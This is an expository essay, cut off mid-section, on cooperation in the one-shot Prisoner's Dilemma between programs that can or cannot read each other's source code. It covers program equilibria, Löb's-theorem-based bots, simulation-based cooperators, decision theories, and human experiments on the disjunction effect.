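# Conditional Cooperation and Defection Between Agents That Do Not Know Each Other's Source Code

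## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and what reading source code changes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners who can each stay silent or confess. In the one-shot version, the players choose at the same time and meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

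Much of the literature on the game looks for conditions under which self-interested players would cooperate. One candidate is that each player makes its choice depend on what the other will choose. A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates only if it judges that the other's cooperation depends sufficiently on its own. When both players are programs that can read each other's source code, one can write such an agent and prove what it does. Most agents that meet cannot read each other's code, and whether they can still be conditional cooperators in any useful sense is disputed. The case of full access is the benchmark for that dispute.

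### Payoffs and the argument for defection

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, while defecting changes neither. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player can reach this conclusion knowing only its own payoffs, without assuming anything about the other's rationality. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice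 alone.

The argument for defection compares the two acts while holding the other player's choice fixed, which looks odd if the other player is an exact replica of me, built so that we necessarily do the same thing. We then get 2 each if we cooperate and 0 each if we defect, so it seems that I should cooperate. The reply is that my act has no influence on my replica's act, so I gain 1 by defecting whatever my replica does.

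Whether to cooperate with a replica depends on one's theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, so it recommends defecting against the replica. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that, if performed, would lead the agent to expect the best outcome. An agent's cooperation is excellent evidence that its replica cooperates, so EDT recommends cooperating.

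Two other families of theories start from the decision procedure, the rule or algorithm that turns an agent's information into a choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), tell an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure, or anything that depends on it, is computed. My replica computes the same procedure, so I should cooperate. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose the policy that was best according to its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. A policy is a plan for every observation the agent might make. Both families rely on logical correlation, a dependence between the outputs of two decision procedures without any causal link between the choices.

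A program's decision procedure is its source code, which specifies what the program does with any input. Human institutions have a looser equivalent, such as a company's bylaws, but individual people have no such text. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) observes that one company can read another's bylaws. A reader can learn a good deal from them about how the company will decide.

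### Submitting programs instead of moves

Now let each player write a program that will play on its behalf. Each program receives the source code of the other program as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players collect the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the condition this way: if U₁(p, q) is player 1's payoff when the players submit p and q, then (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

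U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p that player 1 may submit,

and the same holds for player 2. They also require every admissible program to halt and output a move, whichever admissible program it faces.

This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the program game, not of the original game. A player's move in the original game cannot affect the other player's move, whereas the program a player submits is an input to the other program and can change what it does. Defecting still dominates cooperating as a move, but "always defect" no longer dominates every other program. Even a follower of CDT can accept this, because a player's submission is one of the causes of the other program's output.

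van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its further formalisation to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. R. Preston McAfee had it in 1984, and Ariel Rubinstein discussed it in 1998. All of them found the same program. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

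If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the player who switched earns at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game that has no cooperative equilibrium in its plain form.

Tennenholtz used the same device to prove a more general theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself if the other did its worst. With the payoffs above, that minimum is 0. So one program can always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60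 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4 respectively, if each program defects whenever the other's text differs from the agreed one. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its program if the other's always defects. Reading source code makes cooperation possible but does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

CliqueBot fails to cooperate if the two programs' texts differ at all, even by an extra space. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who has written much of the recent work on these programs, gives an example in which one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule but defect against each other because the wording differs. Players who can talk beforehand can agree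 on a text, but players who write independently almost certainly won't produce the same one. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expect a population of such programs to split into incompatible cliques that defect against each other.

### DupocBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would judge the other program by what it does rather than by its exact text. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", does this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The proof must follow from standard axioms of arithmetic, which can also express claims about programs. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot, and they credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof of how it behaves against itself.

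No program can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and if the axioms prove only true statements, the other program does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never receives the −1 payoff for cooperating alone.

When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate, provided that they are allowed to search through long enough proofs. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which suggests an endless regress, two failed searches and mutual defection. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several talks, to predict the outcome. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

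The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. It says that if a system of axioms proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some sentence P, then it also proves P. A sound system therefore can't prove this statement for every sentence, only for the sentences it proves anyway.

Let P be the sentence "both DupocBots cooperate". If P has a proof, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and its own code then makes it cooperate, so P is true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, and the axioms are strong enough to carry it out, so they prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, they also prove P. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

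Barasz and colleagues write the argument in symbols without assuming that the two programs are identical. Let A mean "the first program cooperates", B mean "the second program cooperates", and □ mean "there is a proof that". The programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (A and B), and "A and B" follows by Löb's theorem.

The proof may still seem to come out of nowhere. Critch and colleagues sketch how it arises, roughly as follows.

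1. Construct a sentence S that says: "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The axioms can then prove S and can also prove that S has a proof. Put together, these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is what S says, and steps 2 and 3 have just proved it.
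4. S therefore has a proof, and by S itself both programs cooperate.

The regress never starts, because a single finite proof refers to itself where one expected an infinite stack of proofs about proofs.

A real program cannot search forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when each program considers only proofs up to some fixed length, and that the two programs' limits can differ as long as both are large enough. The naive method, which tries every string in alphabetical order, takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues respond that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a program that tries the right proof first finishes at once.

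DupocBot also cooperates with programs that differ from it in their spacing, their programming language or, within limits, even their axioms. But the same logic doesn't always lead to cooperation. Critch and colleagues also examine CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. When two CupodBots meet, the same theorem yields a proof that both defect, and so they do. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compares these proofs to self-fulfilling prophecies. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes, and the programs' dispositions determine which one occurs.

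Two variants come closer to the idea of a conditional cooperator. The first, which Critch and colleagues call CIMCIC, looks for a proof of the weaker claim "if I cooperate, then the other program cooperates". This is trivial to prove against an exact copy, since both halves of the claim are then the same, and only slightly harder against a copy with different spacing. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. The second variant, PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, corrects a flaw in DupocBot, which cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. PrudentBot also checks that the other program's cooperation is conditional. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

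### Running the other program instead of reading it

Proofs about programs are rare outside logic papers. A more natural approach is to run the other program and copy its move. This works unless the other program does the same, in which case each keeps simulating the other and neither ever outputs a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program, with the ε program's source code as input, and copies the resulting move.

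Suppose that two of these programs meet, with ε = 0.05. With probability 0.95 the first simulates the second, which with probability 0.95 simulates the first in turn, and so on. At each level the program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 19 simulations on average. The program at the bottom cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate and earn 2 every time.

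Against a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates by chance in 5 per cent of games and otherwise copies the defection. The constant defector earns an average of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, whereas a cooperating program would earn 2. The ε program loses an average of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it is slightly exploitable, unlike DupocBot.

It is worth checking programs that cooperate only some of the time. If the other program cooperates with probability q, the ε program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The other player then earns

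3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

With ε = 0.05, the payoff is 0.15 + 1.85q, which increases with q and is highest at full cooperation. The payoff increases with q as long as ε is below 2/3, which agrees with the bound in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The payoffs in that paper are each 1 higher than the ones used here.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The one-shot game has no previous move, so the program copies the opponent's simulated move instead.

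To cooperate, the ε program only has to run the other program, whereas DupocBot has to prove things about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still feed it an input and observe what it does. The ε program also treats two programs that behave alike the same way, even if their source code differs.

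Being able to run the other program is still a demanding assumption. The simulated program must be the one that will actually play. It must receive the ε program's true code both in the simulation and in the game, because otherwise its simulated choice isn't reliable evidence of its actual one. It must also be unable to tell the simulation from the game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game.

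Oesterheld proved that DupocBot, CIMCIC and the ε program cooperate in every pairing despite their different designs, and so does PrudentBot once its test allows for the ε program's occasional cooperation with defectors. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε program cooperates, and the ε program copies DupocBot if DupocBot cooperates, so Löb's theorem applies again. The exact-copy program defects against all of the others, and they defect against it.

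Actual contests have been less encouraging. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, code analysis proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). A successor tournament gave the programs a ready-made way to simulate their opponents. I would not read much into the rankings, since a contest among amateurs' short programs is far from an equilibrium, but they do show that access to an opponent's code does not guarantee a usable prediction of what it will do.

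### What access to the code supplies

An agent with full access to the other's source code can predict the other's choice, has proof that the code it sees is the code that will run, and knows that the other agent is in the same position. The rules of the program game guarantee all three, so it is easy to overlook how much each one matters.

Predicting the other player's move does not by itself give a player a reason to cooperate. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate regardless earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Source code is more informative than a predicted move because it shows how the other program would respond to any program it might face. Someone who reads DupocBot's code learns that provable cooperation earns 2 and anything else earns at most 0. Cooperation is the better choice because the other side's response depends on one's own program, and the other side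 also needs a prediction to respond that way.

The proof of authenticity matters because a player can gain so much by showing one program and running another. If a player displays the exact-copy program but secretly runs one that always defects, an honest exact-copy program on the other side finds a match, cooperates and gets −1, while the cheat gets 3. DupocBot and the ε program can be exploited in the same way if they analyse or simulate the displayed code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about human players who can see each other's intentions, questioning why a player would be expected to carry out an intention if it would gain by ignoring it. This doubt does not apply to a submitted program, because its author can no longer interfere, but it does apply when nobody guarantees that the displayed program is the one that runs.

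Mutual awareness is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. If player 1 submits DupocBot but player 2 doesn't know that any program will read its own, player 2 has every reason to submit "always defect", since as far as it knows, nothing it writes can affect player 1's move. Both then get 0, even though the programs had access to each other's authentic source code. Milder doubts do less harm. A player who knows that the programs read each other, but isn't sure that the other player knows it, loses nothing by submitting DupocBot if the other program always defects, because DupocBot then earns 0 and no program could earn more.

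Critch and colleagues sketch how two institutions might achieve this kind of cooperation without being programs. Each sends representatives to inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel. Both then sign a document that records the findings and states that each institution cooperates once it concludes that the other will. The document is not a contract and imposes no penalties. If the arrangement works, it is because the inspections make the descriptions credible and the shared document lets each side know what the other has learned.

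### Ways of knowing less

People are not fully transparent to each other, but they predict each other well enough that one might call them "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. An agent's knowledge of another agent can be incomplete in several ways, and each removes a different part of what the program game provides.

An agent may see nothing of what the other player submits. Its program then can't respond to the submission, and Duclaux and colleagues note that the program's author is in effect choosing a move in the original game. The dominance argument therefore applies in full. Any remaining reason to cooperate has to come from something the agent believed before the game began, for instance that the other player is its replica.

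An agent may see only the other's past behaviour, be able to query it without looking inside it, or know only some sign of similarity, such as that both come from the same company or model family. Some recent work studies programs that receive such partial information. Past behaviour shows an agent's moves but not what they depended on, so a long run of cooperation fits a program that cooperates with everyone just as well as it fits DupocBot. The right response differs between the two, because defecting earns 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 0 against DupocBot. Queries can distinguish them if the agent can vary what the other believes it is facing. With similarity, it is unclear how much two agents must share before their choices correlate, and whether what they share is what determines those choices.

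An agent may be unable to verify what the other player claims about itself. The other player can announce that it runs DupocBot and even send the bot's complete source code, but a defector can do the same just as easily and has more to gain from being believed. Unless honest agents can do something that dishonest ones can't do, or can't do easily, the receiver learns nothing from the message about which program the other player runs.

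If player 2 can read player 1's source code but player 1 cannot read player 2's, player 2 learns what player 1 will do and does better by defecting in either case. David Hume gives a similar example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The first could help the second today in the hope of help tomorrow, but once the second has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the favour. The first foresees this and doesn't help. If player 1 knew that player 2 was bound to copy its move, it would be choosing between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. But it would then know player 2's decision procedure, which this case rules out. On AXRP, Oesterheld notes that auctions with published rules are a working example of one-sided transparency, since the auctioneer publicly commits to an algorithm and the bidders respond to it.

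Finally, each agent may be unsure what the other knows. Each may have a picture of the other that is accurate enough to support cooperation if both could rely on it, but still be unable to tell whether the other knows anything about it. The program game rules out this uncertainty by assumption. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, make the set of admissible programs common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Without some such assumption, a conditional cooperator may defect against another because it suspects that the other hasn't recognised it.

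## Expecting a choice and expecting a choice that depends on one's own

Suppose an agent learns that the other player has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. That doesn't tell it whether to cooperate, because it doesn't know whether the chance would be the same if it defected. A conditional cooperator needs both x, the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and y, the same probability given that the agent defects. If x and y are equal, the agent's forecast is the same whichever choice it makes. If x is larger, the agent believes that the other's choice depends on its own, at least in the sense that its own choice is evidence about the other's.

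An agent that cooperates gets 2 with probability x and −1 with probability 1 − x, so its expected payoff is

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1.

An agent that defects gets 3 with probability y and otherwise 0, so its expected payoff is 3y. Cooperating is better if 3x − 1 is greater than 3y, or in other words if

x − y > 1/3.

The choice depends only on the difference x − y. A player who cooperates gives up 1 for certain and raises the chance of receiving 3 by x − y, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when x − y exceeds 1/3. If cooperating meant giving up c to give the other player b, the difference would have to exceed c/b. In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs can't be separated into a fixed loss and a fixed gift, and x and y then carry different weights.

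An agent with x = 0.9 and y = 0.8 expects the other player to cooperate whatever it does itself. Cooperating is worth 1.7 to this agent and defecting is worth 2.4, so it should defect. An agent with x = 0.5 and y = 0.1 sees only an even chance that the other player will cooperate, even if it cooperates itself. But cooperating is worth 0.5 to this agent and defecting is worth 0.3, so it should cooperate. The first agent trusts the other player far more but has less reason to cooperate. Evidence that the other player is generous, or has usually cooperated in the past, tends to raise x and y together without increasing the difference between them.

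A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two extremes. If both players run exactly the same algorithm, x is 1 and y is 0. If their algorithms have nothing in common, x equals y and both players should defect. The post argues that all rational players fall under the first case because the game is symmetric and has only one rational answer. The commenter objects that two rational agents can still decide in very different ways, and I think the objection is right. Justifying particular values of x and y is a separate problem from deciding what to do with them.

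A causal decision theorist rejects this use of x and y. They can accept both numbers as accurate beliefs, but since neither act causes the other player's choice, they use a single probability p for both acts, and defecting is then better by 1 whatever p is. In their view, the second agent lowers its own payoff by 1 by cooperating, and gains only evidence that the other player will cooperate. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) agrees for a game played once, and finds a case for the cooperative choice only when the game repeats indefinitely. Evidential decision theory uses the 1/3 condition as it stands.

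### Three rules for using a prediction

Now suppose that two agents predict each other perfectly. What they do depends on how they use their predictions. Three simple rules are:

- **Copy:** do what I expect the other to do.
- **Opposite:** do the opposite of what I expect the other to do.
- **Match:** cooperate if and only if the other cooperates if and only if I do.

A pair of choices is consistent if both agents, having predicted each other correctly, would make exactly those choices under their rules.

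"The other cooperates if and only if I do" is true when the two choices are the same, so the match rule requires the agent to cooperate if the choices are the same and to defect if they differ. If the other player cooperates, the agent obeys the rule whatever it does, because cooperating makes the choices the same and defecting makes them differ. If the other player defects, the agent breaks the rule whatever it does, because defecting makes the choices the same, which requires cooperation, and cooperating makes them differ, which requires defection.

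The six pairings come out as follows.

| Rules | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|
| Copy and copy | Two: both cooperate, or both defect |
| Opposite and opposite | Two: one cooperates and the other defects, either way round |
| Copy and opposite | None |
| Match and match | One: both cooperate |
| Match and copy | One: both cooperate |
| Match and opposite | One: the match agent defects and the other cooperates |

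Two copying agents can both cooperate or both defect, and their predictions are correct either way. The rule does not favour mutual cooperation (payoff 2) over mutual defection (payoff 0). A copying agent and an opposite agent have no consistent outcome, so at least one of them must mispredict or fail to follow its rule.

These two cases resemble the Liar and the Truth Teller, two puzzles in logic. The Liar, "this sentence is false", can be neither true nor false without contradiction, while the Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", can be either. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) draws the same parallel for choices that refer to themselves. It considers the Truth Teller as faulty as the Liar because, although the Truth Teller leads to no contradiction, anyone who tries to work out its truth value goes in an endless circle. Two copying agents that wait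 for each other's prediction are in the same position.

The LessWrong post says that two opposite agents have no answer. This is correct if the players must choose alike, as the post assumes, because in each of the two consistent outcomes, one player cooperates and the other defects.

The match rule seems to do better, since two agents that follow it have mutual cooperation as their only consistent outcome. But against an agent that always defects it has no consistent outcome, even though the agent following it still has to do something. "If and only if" compares only the two choices actually made, while a conditional cooperator needs to know what the other player would do if it cooperates and if it defects. The rule could instead be read as "cooperate if the other would cooperate if I did and would defect if I did", with x = 1 and y = 0.

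In other words, the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. An agent following the rule then defects against anyone who always defects or always cooperates. But when two agents follow this version, there are again two consistent outcomes. They can both cooperate, each judging that the other responds to it, or both defect, each judging that the other's choice is fixed.

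Perfect mutual prediction therefore guarantees only that any outcome will be consistent. Which outcome occurs depends on how the agents arrive at their predictions. DupocBot's search for a proof determines the outcome when it meets its copy, as does the small chance of unconditional cooperation in Oesterheld's program. Agents that merely "expect" each other's choices have no such method of determining the outcome.

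### How accurate the predictions must be

Philosophers usually discuss prediction and choice through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but people who take only the opaque box nearly always end up with more money than people who take both.

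Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are a symmetric version of Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner is in the position of the player in Newcomb's problem, and what each receives depends on the other's choice. Lewis (1979) uses the same sums of money in both problems. A prisoner who informs on the other keeps $1,000, and one who declines causes the other to receive $1 million in an opaque box.

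In Newcomb's problem only the player is predictable. Brams assumes that both prisoners are predictable and treats one as a leader and the other as a follower. This avoids the circularity that arises when two agents each copy the other. A leader who expects the follower to predict and copy its choice will cooperate. But the leader must also be able to predict the follower, because otherwise the follower would defect. If the leader predicts that the follower would defect, it has no reason to cooperate, and both get 0.

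How good do the predictions have to be? Suppose that each player predicts the other correctly with probability a, whichever choice the other makes, and then does what it predicts the other will do. If the agent cooperates, the other player foresees this with probability a and cooperates, so x = a. If the agent defects, the other player wrongly expects cooperation with probability 1 − a, so y = 1 − a. The condition becomes

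a − (1 − a) > 1/3, or a > 2/3.

At an accuracy of 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.2. At 75 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.25 and defecting 0.75.

The threshold depends on the stakes. With prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, it is 75 per cent, according to the LessWrong post. In Lewis's version, cooperating costs $1,000 and gives the other player $1 million, so any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

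High predictive accuracy is enough to meet these thresholds only if the other player uses its prediction to match the agent's choice, which makes x larger than y. If it foresees the agent's choice 99 per cent of the time and does the opposite, x = 0.01 and y = 0.99. If it foresees the choice perfectly but always defects, x = y = 0. The predictions must also be accurate for both choices. In a population where 95 per cent of players defect, someone who always predicts defection is right 95 per cent of the time but can't tell a cooperator from a defector.

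Gaifman makes a related objection to Lewis, who thought that even mild similarity between two players would make a figure above 50.05 per cent plausible. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will land heads about equally often over many tosses, but seeing how one lands doesn't help us predict how the other will land. Similarity of that kind supports the same plain forecast for both players, but it doesn't by itself make x larger than y.

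### Can an agent predict its own choice?

If an agent can predict the choice of a player who reasons exactly as it does, it can also predict its own choice, and so seems to have nothing left to decide. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people can't know what they will choose while still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent shouldn't even assign probabilities to its own choices.

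The 1/3 condition survives this objection because it doesn't include the probability that the agent will cooperate. Gaifman credits Spohn himself with the observation that expected utility needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each act. If the earlier agent with x = 0.5 and y = 0.1 thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating, its plain forecast of the other's cooperation is 14 per cent. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance, the forecast is 46 per cent. In both cases, cooperating is worth 0.5 and defecting 0.3. The only difficulty arises when the agent is certain what it will do. If it is certain it will defect, x is not well defined, because the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't cover events with probability zero.

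Another reply is that a choice can be predictable without the agent having the prediction. The LessWrong post describes deciding as the process of finding out what one will do. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know the result of its reasoning until it has finished, and by then it has decided. An example from Gaifman fits this view. Someone who has settled their preferences is slowly calculating which option is best, when a faster friend who knows those preferences tells them what they will choose. They can take the friend's word and stop calculating. This is coherent, because they had already chosen to take whichever option the calculation favoured.

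Gaifman still rejects the usual argument for cooperating with a twin. According to him, an agent's reasons may refer to its options but not to its choosing them, except when the agent wants its choice to convey something to someone else. The argument "My twin and I reason alike, so if I choose to cooperate, he will choose to cooperate for the same reasons" breaks this rule. He adds that the argument undermines itself, because once I conclude that my twin will cooperate, I can do better by defecting.

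I find this last step less convincing than the rest. It assumes the twin's cooperation is settled, but the only reason to expect it was that I would cooperate too. Someone who believes that x = 1 and y = 0 must expect the twin to make the same last-minute switch.

Gaifman does accept a version of the argument that avoids the circle. If there are facts that make the other player likely to do whatever the agent does, and the agent can state them without referring to either player's reasons, then cooperating has the higher expected utility. But an agent that thinks its choice has no bearing on the other's must set x equal to y. So the disagreement is about what "bearing" means. Gaifman thinks causation usually settles whether one choice bears on the other, but may not be enough in cases like Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist holds that only causation matters.

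### What people do when they know the other's choice

Once an agent knows what the other player has chosen, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other player's. Then x and y are both 1 or both 0, so x − y is 0 and the agent should defect. If the agent doesn't know, x − y may be above 1/3. An agent that follows the 1/3 condition would then cooperate, even though it would defect if it learned the other player's choice, whichever it was.

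Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found this pattern in people playing one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Before choosing, subjects learned in some games that the other player had defected, in others that the other player had cooperated, and in the rest nothing about the other player's choice. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports that subjects cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. In 25 per cent of cases, the same person defected when they knew the other's choice, whichever it was, and cooperated when they didn't know it. A 2006 replication found rates of 9, 16 and 34 per cent, in the same order.

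The rate of 37 per cent is hard to explain as guesswork. If subjects who didn't know the other's choice had guessed it and then acted as though they knew, their rate of cooperation would have fallen between 3 and 16 per cent. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose the same act whether or not an event occurs should choose that act without knowing whether it occurs. The LessWrong post cites a restriction on this principle, due to Richard Jeffrey and Judea Pearl, that it holds only if the act doesn't affect the probability of the event. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether one's own cooperation affects the probability of the other's in the relevant sense.

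The subjects may not have been thinking about correlation. Shafir and Tversky argue that people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain, so they see the advantage of defecting when they know the other player's choice but miss it when they don't. Another explanation is that people who don't know the other's choice look at the whole payoff table and notice that mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection. Shafir and Tversky also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other's even though they know it can't.

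Daley and Sadowski (2017) turn magical thinking into a formal model. Each player acts as if there were a probability α that the other's choice will match its own, and a probability 1 − α that the other chooses independently. If an independent player cooperates with probability p, then

x = α + (1 − α)p and y = (1 − α)p,

so x − y = α. With the payoffs used here, a player cooperates if its α is above 1/3, whatever p is. The model describes how people behave, and it doesn't imply that the beliefs are justified or even that anyone consciously holds them.

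Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tried to separate confusion from magical thinking as causes of the effect. Their subjects played against a computer. Some games had awkward payoffs such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, and others had round ones such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. If confusion causes the effect, round numbers should weaken it. In a second experiment, they told a new group that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began, which should weaken any feeling that the subjects' choices could influence those moves.

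| Percentage who cooperated | Knew the other defected | Knew the other cooperated | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 12 | 11 | 27 |
| Round payoffs | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 10 | 16 | 14 |

Each change weakened the effect, and it disappeared when both were made. This suggests that at least some of the cooperation came from confusion and some from a sense of influence. An evidential decision theorist wouldn't care that the computer had moved first, since a choice can be evidence about something that has already happened. But the experiments had only 33 and 27 subjects, and in samples that small, a difference may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. A computer is also a poor substitute for an opponent who thinks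 like the subject.

Asking people to predict the other player's choice also changes what they do. Busemeyer and colleagues report that in two experiments Rachel Croson published in 1999, cooperation fell from 77.5 to 55 per cent and from 62.5 to 42.5 per cent when subjects had to make this prediction first. Predicting the other's choice may make it feel fixed, so that the case for defecting becomes as clear as it is to someone who knows what the other chose.

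The subjects' predictions also correlated with their own choices. The figures for Croson's first experiment imply that about two thirds of the cooperators predicted cooperation, compared with under a fifth of the defectors. This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't establish a large gap between x and y. People who follow the copy rule would produce the same pattern, because they would cooperate when they expected cooperation, without believing that their choice was evidence of the other's.

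In a 2020 experiment by Tesar, some subjects chose before predicting and others predicted first. Of those who chose first, 65 per cent cooperated and 52 per cent predicted cooperation. Of those who predicted first, 42 per cent cooperated and 39 per cent predicted it. The higher forecasts after choosing fit John Orbell and Robyn Dawes's hypothesis that people often base their expectations of others on their own behaviour and tendencies, which has empirical support according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The forecasts could also have been higher because subjects who had already cooperated wanted to think that they hadn't been foolish.

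## Logical correlation and how decision theories use it

People who forecast another player's choice from their own treat themselves as a sample of how people choose. This is reasonable only if something makes the two choices agree, and when the players have no contact, it can't be that one choice causes the other. In the literature on copies and similar agents, the link is usually logical correlation. Two outputs are logically correlated for a given person if that person is unsure what they are, neither output causes the other, and learning one would change the probability of the other because of how the two calculations are related. If A is the statement that one procedure outputs "cooperate" and B is the statement that the other one does, the person's probabilities satisfy

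P(B | A) ≠ P(B | not A).

For an agent that runs the first procedure and always acts on its output, these two probabilities are x and y.

### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare such procedures to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too.

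Suppose a person can't remember whether to carry a 1 in a sum, so they think the answer is equally likely to be 7336 or 7236. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo each show the right answer 99 per cent of the time and the other number otherwise. Before looking at either, the person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the one in Tokyo shows 7336. If they see 7336 on the one in Paris, that chance rises to 98 per cent, and if they see 7236, it falls to 2 per cent.

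By contrast, if a scribe in Paris copies down what the calculator there displays, her note matches the display because of a causal influence. Tampering with the display would change her note but nothing in Tokyo.

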